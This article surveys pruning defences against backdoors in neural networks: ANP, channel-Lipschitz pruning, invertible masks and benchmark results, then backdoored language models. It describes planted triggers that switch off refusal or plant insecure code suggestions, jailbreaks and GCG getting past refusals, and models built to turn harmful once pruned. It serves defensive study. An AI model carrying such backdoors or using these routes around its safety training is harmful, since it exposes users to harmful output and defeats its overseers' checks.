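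*w* and *b* are the network's weights and constant terms, *n* is the number of neurons, and *L* is the loss on clean pictures. δ and ξ are the relative changes to each neuron's weights and constant term. The first part of the objective keeps the network accurate, and the second makes it stable under the worst changes. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2 and ε to 0.4. In the example, when the mask value is 0, the weighted input is at most 0.4. The sum is then at most 0.4 − 0.66 = −0.26, so the neuron stays inactive.

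Each iteration has three steps:

1. Take 128 clean pictures and give every neuron random changes δ and ξ between −0.4 and 0.4.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to these changes, move each change by 0.4 in the direction that raises the loss, and bring it back within the limits.
3. Hold the changes fixed, adjust the masks by one gradient step to reduce the whole objective, and keep them between 0 and 1.

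The second step applies FGSM to neurons instead of pixels. It needs the random start because an inactive neuron has a gradient of zero. In the example, about 39% of random starts activate the neuron, and the gradient then shows how to increase its effect.

After 2,000 iterations, the defender deletes every neuron whose mask value is below 0.2 and leaves the other weights unchanged, with no fine-tuning. Many image networks rescale each neuron's output to a standard range, which would cancel the changes, so in those networks Wu and Wang apply the changes and masks to the rescaling instead. A ResNet-18 has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so the method learns few values and can work with little data.

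The tests used 500 clean images, or 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The six backdoors were BadNets, Blend with a noise pattern, two versions of IAB (one with a single target class, the other with a different target for each original class), and two clean-label attacks, CLB and SIG. The results are averages over five runs.

| Backdoor | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, ANP | Attack success, before | Attack success, fine-pruning | Attack success, ANP |
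|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.73% | 90.20% | 99.97% | 5.34% | 0.45% |
| Blend | 94.82% | 93.44% | 100.0% | 65.39% | 0.46% |
| IAB, one target | 93.89% | 92.62% | 98.49% | 20.73% | 0.88% |
| IAB, all classes | 94.10% | 92.79% | 92.88% | 32.36% | 0.86% |
| CLB | 93.78% | 92.67% | 99.94% | 3.40% | 3.98% |
| SIG | 93.64% | 93.40% | 94.26% | 0.32% | 0.28% |

ANP almost completely removed all six backdoors and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points on average. Plain fine-tuning with a high learning rate also reduced attack success to about 10% or less, but lowered clean accuracy by 7 points.

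To check that the neuron changes were responsible, Wu and Wang also trained the masks without them. No mask then came close to zero. Pruning more than 5% of neurons in order of their mask values still removed the BadNets backdoor, but clean accuracy fell sharply because the method deleted useful neurons too. In a small MNIST network, they removed a backdoor by deleting just two neurons in the second layer, which left clean accuracy at 99.04%. Deleting 150 neurons in the fully connected layer worked less well and reduced clean accuracy to 92.48%, so the choice of layer can matter more than the number of neurons pruned.

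ANP's success can depend strongly on its settings, although Wu and Wang describe it as insensitive to them. In their own results for the Blend attack, with ε = 0.1, one gradient step per iteration left the attack success rate at 65.19%, while ten steps reduced it to 0.90%. With ε = 0.4, one step reduced it to 0.46%, but ten steps left it at 31.34%. They suggest that too strong a search makes ordinary neurons look suspicious too. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't tell which combination of settings has worked. Wu and Wang propose tuning the settings on a known backdoor, which helps only if the unknown one behaves similarly.

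### Channel-Lipschitz pruning

ANP measures how sensitive the network's answer is to changes in a neuron. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) instead measures how sensitive a channel, the output of one filter, is to changes in the picture. A channel that detects a small trigger has to respond strongly to a small change.

They bounded the Lipschitz constant of channel *k* in layer *l* by

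$$\mathrm{Lip}(F_k)\ \le\ \|w_k\|_2\ \prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\|W_i\|_2$$

where *w_k* contains the channel's own weights and the product covers the spectral norms of all earlier layers. That product made the bounds for whole networks very loose. Here it is the same for every channel in a layer, so it has no effect on how they rank. The defender only has to compare the channels' own norms. For a filter, Zheng and colleagues arrange the weights in a matrix with one row per input channel and take its spectral norm. All of this comes from the network's weights, so the method needs no pictures.

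Channel-Lipschitz pruning (CLP) deletes every channel whose norm is more than *u* standard deviations above the average for its layer. Zheng and colleagues used *u* = 3 for CIFAR-10 and *u* = 5 for Tiny ImageNet.

Suppose a layer has 16 channels. Eight have a norm of 0.9, seven have a norm of 1.1, and one has a norm of 4. The average is 1.18 and the standard deviation is 0.73, so the threshold for *u* = 3 is 1.18 + 3 × 0.73, or about 3.38. CLP deletes the channel with norm 4 and keeps the rest. If one of the channels with norm 0.9 had a norm of 4 instead, the average would rise to 1.38, the standard deviation to 1.00, and the threshold to 4.36, so CLP would delete neither outlier. Most layers in a ResNet are much wider, so two such outliers would not raise the threshold above their own norms, but the rule still works only if outliers are rare.

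A large norm doesn't prove that a channel is sensitive, since its large weights may apply to inputs that hardly vary. Zheng and colleagues therefore compared the bound with a measure they introduced, the trigger-activated change. In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, the two were strongly correlated, and most channels that reacted exceptionally strongly to the trigger also had unusually high bounds. Iwahana and colleagues later estimated the trigger-activated change without the trigger.

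On CIFAR-10, CLP reduced average attack success over seven backdoors from 98.72% to 2.81%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.67 points. The highest remaining rate was 9.88%, for IAB. On Tiny ImageNet, average attack success fell from 97.47% to 1.89%, and clean accuracy fell by about one point. The method took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor. Zheng and colleagues report that CLP did better than ANP, but three of their seven CIFAR-10 results for ANP are identical to those for another defence, in both clean accuracy and attack success. This is probably a copying error, so the CIFAR-10 comparison is unreliable.

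The best threshold depends on the network and the attack. Values of *u* between 3 and 4 worked reasonably well on most of the networks tested, but the best value for a VGG-16 was about 9, which did not work on the others. For one clean-label attack, only a narrow range of thresholds removed the backdoor without harming accuracy. CLP needs no data to run, but a defender without clean pictures cannot check whether the threshold has damaged the network.

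### Tests by other researchers

In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran 12 attacks against 16 defences on four datasets, poisoning between 0.1% and 10% of the training data. They scored each defence by how much it reduced attack success, minus any loss of clean accuracy. ANP scored well on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB but much worse on Tiny ImageNet. Most defences removed BadNets easily, but Blend was difficult for all of them on all four datasets. CLP left more of the backdoor in place as the share of poisoned data rose, although Zheng and colleagues had found that this share made little difference.

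Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tested twelve existing attacks on a ResNet-18 with 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned. The table gives attack success rates after each defence, including FT-SAM, a fine-tuning defence that also uses sensitivity. At each step, FT-SAM finds a small change to the weights that raises the loss, then updates the weights to reduce the loss under that change. Among the attacks, Narcissus is a clean-label attack, and Adap-blend is designed to make the network's internal representations of triggered pictures resemble those of clean ones.

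| Backdoor | Fine-pruning | ANP | CLP | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 71.71% | 1.06% | 49.02% | 2.84% |
| Blend | 99.99% | 0.33% | 0.54% | 1.73% |
| WaNet | 4.60% | 0.49% | 2.12% | 1.03% |
| Narcissus | 96.54% | 49.18% | 97.82% | 23.98% |
| Adap-blend | 95.50% | 67.73% | 99.62% | 22.40% |
| Average of all twelve | 56.3% | 15.8% | 22.7% | 5.4% |

Both sensitivity methods did much better than fine-pruning, which deletes the least active neurons. But neither was reliable against Narcissus or Adap-blend, and CLP left nearly half of the BadNets backdoor's effect. CLP also found Blend more easily than BadNets here, although the linear calculation for pixel triggers predicts the reverse, because a small patch should need larger weights than a pattern spread over the picture. Something other than the trigger's size must therefore also affect a channel's norm.

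ANP also removed Blend here, in contrast to BackdoorBench, which used a slightly different ResNet-18 and a wider range of poisoning rates.

CLP did worse on larger images. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it left WaNet's attack success rate at 99.78% and IAB's at 84.49%. FT-SAM reduced both below 1%, though it left another attack, AdvDoor, at 98.90%.

Xu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning defences are generally more effective than pruning, but on CIFAR-10 this depends on which defences are compared. Across the twelve attacks, the average attack success rate was about 29% for both their four pruning defences and their five fine-tuning defences. The fine-tuning defence FT-SAM did far better than this average and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.8 points, roughly the same as ANP. Measuring sensitivity may therefore be more useful for deciding how to adjust weights than for choosing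 neurons to delete. Similarly, Iwahana and colleagues' estimate of the trigger's effect worked much better for fine-tuning than for pruning.

### Invertible pruning masks

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, tried to improve pruning by learning two opposite masks at once. One should remove the backdoor and keep the normal task, while its inverse should do the reverse. Each channel has a pruning value *a* and a selection value *s*, both between 0 and 1. If σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and *k* sets how steeply, the two masks are

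$$a' = \sigma\big(k(a-0.5)\big)+s\,\sigma\big(k(0.5-a)\big),\qquad \bar a' = \sigma\big(k(0.5-a)\big)+s\,\sigma\big(k(a-0.5)\big)$$

With their setting of *k* = 20, a channel with *a* = 0.9 and *s* = 0 gets a value of almost 1 in the first mask and almost 0 in the inverse. If *a* is 0.1 instead, the values swap. If *s* = 1, both masks keep the channel whatever *a* is. Including *s* allows for channels that the backdoor and the normal task share, which earlier pruning methods had to keep or delete.

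The defender first trains the masks on clean pictures, so that the first mask preserves the network's answers and the inverse changes them. The method then alternates between two steps. In the first step, it searches for a change to each clean picture that makes the original network and the inversely masked network give the same wrong answer. Such a change is likely to use the backdoor, because the inverse mask has removed channels needed for the normal task. In the second step, it adjusts the masks so that the first mask restores the correct answer on the changed pictures.

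Dunnett and colleagues compared this defence with others in BackdoorBench, using eight attacks, four network designs, three datasets and three poisoning rates. They varied the clean data from 2 to 100 images per class. Each cell in the table gives the median attack success, followed by the median share of the original clean accuracy lost to the defence.

| Defence | 2 pictures per class | 10 per class | 100 per class |
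|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 29.5% / 3.2% | 6.0% / 6.2% | 12.4% / 0.4% |
| ANP | 51.4% / 0.0% | 25.2% / 0.0% | 16.7% / 0.0% |
| Invertible masks | 5.6% / 17.3% | 4.7% / 9.8% | 4.2% / 6.5% |
| FT-SAM | 4.6% / 19.0% | 4.8% / 3.6% | 3.3% / 0.0% |
| SAU (fine-tuning) | 1.9% / 23.5% | 2.0% / 11.6% | 2.3% / 4.5% |

ANP did worse than fine-pruning at every amount of data, although it had done far better in tests by Wu and Wang and by Xu and colleagues. It also did not reduce clean accuracy in the median case, so it may have been deleting too few neurons with these settings. Wu and Wang tested only ResNet-18 in their main comparison, and needed a smaller ε for MobileNet-V2.

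Of the pruning methods, invertible masks had the lowest median attack success but reduced clean accuracy the most. With 100 pictures per class, FT-SAM was better on both measures. The case for invertible masks is strongest when clean data is very scarce, because they then restore the correct answer on triggered pictures more often than FT-SAM does. With two pictures per class, accuracy on triggered pictures was 61% of the network's original clean accuracy for invertible masks and 45% for FT-SAM. With 100 per class, FT-SAM was ahead by 84% to 79%.

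The method also failed in some cases that the medians don't show. On Imagenette, BadNets still worked 63% of the time with 100 pictures per class and about 90% with ten, according to Dunnett and colleagues' own table, although they write that results on this dataset closely match those on the others. Blend was harder to remove than most other attacks, as was SSBA, which, like IAB, uses a different trigger for each picture. In a vision transformer, the method removed BadNets but left IAB's attack success at 67% or more. In one test on traffic signs, raising the sparsity setting from 10 to 15 increased IAB's attack success from 1.1% to 52.1%.

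The method also did not hold up well against an attacker who could query the repaired network and adapt the triggered pictures to it. In six of ten traffic-sign networks, more than half of those pictures produced the attacker's label again. FT-SAM was about as vulnerable on average, and SAU was about 20 points less vulnerable.

### Backdoors that hide in the weights

Deleting sensitive neurons works best when a backdoor depends on a few neurons that stand out. Xu and colleagues measured the trigger-activated change of 512 neurons in networks with existing backdoors and found that some reacted far more strongly than the rest. This helps explain why ANP and CLP remove many backdoors whose triggers are nearly invisible in the image.

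Xu and colleagues' attack, designed to limit changes to a network's parameters, kept a success rate above 70% under every pruning and fine-tuning defence they tried. A backdoor that other researchers had written directly into the weights kept a 100% success rate under two of the five fine-tuning defences, but all four pruning defences reduced its success rate to below 10%.

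## Pruning language models that carry a backdoor

Researchers have also tried pruning on language models. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and generates text by predicting one token after another. An attacker can make a pixel in an image slightly brighter but can only replace a token or add another, so budgets such as 8/255 have no direct equivalent for text. The backdoor's trigger is a word, a phrase, a topic or a style of writing.

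The planted behaviour is also harder to measure than a misclassification. When the trigger is present, the model might answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, or write in a strongly negative tone. Researchers usually have another language model judge from the responses whether the attack succeeded.

Most language models are transformers. Each layer contains attention heads, which pass information between positions in the text, and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. Structured pruning can remove attention heads or MLPs.

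### Five ways of pruning the ToxScreen models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in six language models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights, producing about 800 versions. Some triggers were a single token, while others covered a whole topic. A backdoor trained on phrases about Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with attack success of up to 97%.

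The pruning experiments began from the same assumption as fine-pruning, that a backdoor depends on a few parts of the network. Training on varied text gives a model many overlapping ways to perform a general skill, whereas a backdoor comes from a short round of fine-tuning on a narrow task. If that leaves the backdoor in a small circuit, pruning should destroy it before it destroys general ability. Hughes and colleagues tested five strategies:

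- removing whole attention heads
- removing whole MLP layers
- deleting the smallest weights across the entire model
- deleting the smallest weights within each layer
- deleting weights at random

They applied each pruning method at 10%, 50% and 90% sparsity and compared the results with the unpruned models. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects with four options per question, so guessing scores about 0.25. The unpruned models scored about 0.58. The table shows approximate averages over models and triggers for two planted behaviours.

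| Planted behaviour | Pruning | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal switched off | 50% of attention heads | 21% | 10% | 0.43–0.45 |
| Refusal switched off | 50% of MLP layers | 21% | 7% | 0.43–0.45 |
| Refusal switched off | 50% of single weights | 21% | 2% | 0.30 |
| Negative tone | 50%, structured | 46% | 26% | 0.44 |
| Negative tone | 90% | 46% | 61–81% | 0.24 |

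Hughes and colleagues conclude that their hypothesis holds for the refusal backdoor under structured pruning, because attack success fell by more than half while the models kept about three quarters of their MMLU score. For the tone backdoor, they describe the losses in attack success and MMLU score as comparable. At 90% sparsity, the models scored at chance level on MMLU but produced the negative tone more often than before.

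The contrast at 50% sparsity is smaller than it looks, because the tone backdoor also lost a larger share of its attack success than the model lost of its raw MMLU score. After subtracting the 0.25 that a model gets on MMLU by guessing, structured pruning left 55 to 61% of general ability. It left 57% of the tone backdoor, and 48% of the refusal backdoor after head pruning or 33% after MLP pruning. Only the MLP result is clearly lower than the share of general ability that remained. Deleting single weights left about 10% of the refusal backdoor but only 15% of general ability, so it mostly damaged the model as a whole.

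Pruning lowered the model's MMLU score from 0.58 to 0.44, too large a loss to call the model repaired. Hughes and colleagues report no fine-tuning after pruning, though this might have recovered some of the lost ability. In the image experiments, fine-tuning often removed more of the backdoor than pruning did, but it sometimes brought a backdoor back.

### Where the two backdoors might sit

*ToxScreen*'s explanation is that the refusal backdoor uses a sparser circuit than the knowledge MMLU tests, while the tone backdoor is spread at least as widely as general ability. This is plausible. Refusing is close to a single decision, usually clear from the first few words of a response, so a backdoor may need to interfere with only a few components. Tone affects word choice throughout the response, and many parts of the network could contribute to it.

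The scoring method could also explain these results. For the refusal backdoor, an attack succeeded only if the response carried out the harmful request. If the trigger still switched off refusal but the damaged model wrote nonsense, the attack counted as a failure, so attack success could fall because the model had become less capable. For the tone backdoor, the judge only had to decide whether a response was strongly negative, so the response didn't have to be useful. At 90% sparsity, the judge may have misclassified incoherent text as negative.

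Attack success on prompts without the trigger would help separate these explanations. If a heavily pruned model also seems negative without the trigger, the backdoor isn't causing the negativity. Hughes and colleagues give these rates only for unpruned models, and some were high. Gemma-3-12B complied with 45% of harmful requests without the trigger and 79% with it. The average of 21% before pruning therefore probably includes some compliance that the backdoor didn't cause. It also includes many weak backdoors, since even the best refusal backdoor in Qwen3-4B worked only 22% of the time.

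Another experiment in the same study is evidence against a separate refusal circuit. Hughes and colleagues planted backdoors while training the model to stay close to its original behaviour on text without the trigger. If the refusal backdoor used parts of the network that are inactive on ordinary text, this constraint should hardly have affected it. But average attack success for refusal backdoors was about 9% with the constraint and 39% without it, although the 9% includes a model whose training had collapsed. With that model excluded, tone backdoors still reached about 68% under the constraint. The refusal backdoor may therefore depend on few parts of the network, but it probably shares them with normal behaviour.

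None of this identifies the neurons involved in the backdoor. The three unstructured strategies choose weights by size or at random, and neither method is likely to single out the weights behind a backdoor. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so a weight's size depends mainly on earlier training.

### Fine-pruning a code-completion model

Fine-pruning gave better results on code-completion models. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) studied backdoors that make such a model suggest insecure code. The triggers were ordinary comments, such as licence notices, that already appeared in the victims' files, so the attacker didn't have to add anything when the model was in use.

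They ran 20,000 clean code samples through each poisoned model, deleted the least active 4% or 8% of neurons, and fine-tuned the rest on 3 GB of clean code. The models had 350 million weights, and 2% of their training data was poisoned. The table gives the share of suggestions that were insecure when the trigger was present, with the share without the trigger in brackets. Path traversal appears twice because two versions of the attack targeted it.

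| Insecure suggestion | Before | 4% pruned | 8% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal, first attack | 66% (5%) | 12% (11%) | 8% (9%) |
| Path traversal, second attack | 64% (7%) | 7% (9%) | 6% (6%) |
| Weak encryption | 57% (5%) | 7% (6%) | 6% (6%) |
| Unsafe loading of data | 41% (5%) | 1% (0%) | 1% (1%) |
| Missing certificate check | 17% (5%) | 4% (2%) | 4% (3%) |
| Weak password hashing | 68% (0%) | 15% (0%) | 11% (0%) |

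In the first five rows, the fine-pruned models made insecure suggestions about as often without the trigger as with it, so the remaining ones probably reflect ordinary bad habits in public code. Fine-pruning did not make the models worse at their normal task. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they solved about 5.5 to 5.8% at the first attempt afterwards, compared with 5.1 to 5.3% before.

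The exception was weak password hashing, where the model suggests too few hashing rounds, which makes passwords easier to crack. Even after 8% pruning, 39% of triggered prompts produced at least one insecure suggestion in ten attempts, compared with 3% of prompts without the trigger. A developer who reads several suggestions could still come across the planted one.

Pruning itself may have contributed little to these results. In the original image experiments, attack success collapsed only after pruning had removed at least 68% of a layer's neurons, so removing 4% is very light pruning. The 3 GB of clean code was about as much as the clean part of the data on which the models had learned the backdoor, whereas image defenders typically had 1 to 5% of the training set. Rubel and colleagues did not report fine-tuning without pruning, and they acknowledge that so much reliably clean code is hard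 to obtain.

Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025) did make that comparison in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, but on a different kind of model. They pruned attention heads in BERT, an older and smaller language model, used here to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The triggers were an unusual sentence structure and a distinctive writing style. They tried six ways of choosing which heads to prune, then fine-tuned the pruned model on clean reviews.

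For the sentence-structure trigger, attack success was 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.4% after fine-tuning with a higher learning rate and 31.7% with the best pruning method. For the style trigger, the figures were 35.4%, 28.2% and 28.1%. Raising the learning rate therefore reduced attack success nearly as much as pruning did, and the differences between the two were within the variation across runs. Clean accuracy stayed between about 91% and 93% throughout.

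### Pruning and jailbreaks

Attackers can also target language models at test time with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a safety-trained model answer a request it would normally refuse. For instance, the prompt may ask the model to play a character without rules. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, tested whether light pruning makes models more resistant to jailbreaks.

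They pruned three models with 7 billion weights each, LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2, using an existing method called Wanda. It scores each weight by

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\;\|X_j\|_2$$

where *Xⱼ* lists the values that input *j* takes over a sample of text. A weight of 0.5 on an input with norm 0.1 scores 0.05, while a weight of 0.1 on an input with norm 2 scores 0.2, so Wanda deletes the larger weight first. It removes the same share of the weights leading into each neuron. In their main tests, Hasan and colleagues pruned only the attention layers, by 10%, 20% or 30%, and did no fine-tuning afterwards.

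Attention layers hold about a third of LLaMA-2's weights, so 20% sparsity there removes only about 6% of the model. The test combined 225 harmful tasks with ten jailbreak templates, giving 2,250 prompts. Any response that didn't decline the task counted as a successful jailbreak, even if it was wrong or irrelevant, so a pruned model couldn't score well by writing nonsense.

At 20% sparsity, LLaMA-2 Chat refused an average of 8.5% more often across five categories of task. At 30%, it refused less often than the unpruned model. Vicuna improved moderately and Mistral hardly at all. LLaMA-2 Chat had the most safety training of the three, so pruning may strengthen refusals that a model has already learned but can't add new ones.

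Pruning LLaMA-2 Chat to 20% sparsity reduced its general ability slightly. Its MMLU score fell from 48.3% to 47.5%, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 19.7% to 18.2%. At 30% sparsity, the mathematics score was 15.5%, about a fifth lower than the unpruned model's. These benchmarks don't measure whether the pruned model also refused more harmless requests.

Hasan and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation, which connects it to the overfitting argument. In the pruned model, the words of the harmful request attended more to one another and less to the surrounding template, an effect that also peaked at 20% sparsity. The pruned model also assigned lower probability to the template text. Both measurements fit the explanation, but neither shows that the change in attention caused the extra refusals.

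Two further tests gave weaker support. On 5,720 prompts built from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, the unpruned LLaMA-2 Chat failed to refuse 21. The pruned model failed to refuse 14 at 20% sparsity, the best result, and 25 at 30%. The other test used GCG, an automated attack that uses the model's gradients to find a string of tokens that gets past its refusals. GCG succeeded on four of ten requests without pruning, five at 10% sparsity, four at 20%, none at 30% and four at 40%.

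Hasan and colleagues call the result at 30% statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.03. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small samples, gives about 0.09, before any correction for the four sparsities they compared. Hand-written jailbreaks also worked better at 30% than before pruning. GCG was the only attack that adapted to the model, so the evidence that pruning resists a determined attacker comes from ten requests.

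*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) argues that pruning instead makes a model easier to jailbreak, because it brings harmful and legitimate prompts closer together in the model's internal representation, so the model has more trouble telling them apart. Both accounts could be right at different sparsities, since LLaMA-2 Chat became less safe at 30%. The choice of weights also matters. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Wei and colleagues showing that removing a carefully chosen set of weights can undo a model's safety training.

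Egashira and colleagues showed that an attacker can prepare a model that looks benign until its user prunes it. After pruning, such a model complied with up to 95.7% of harmful requests.
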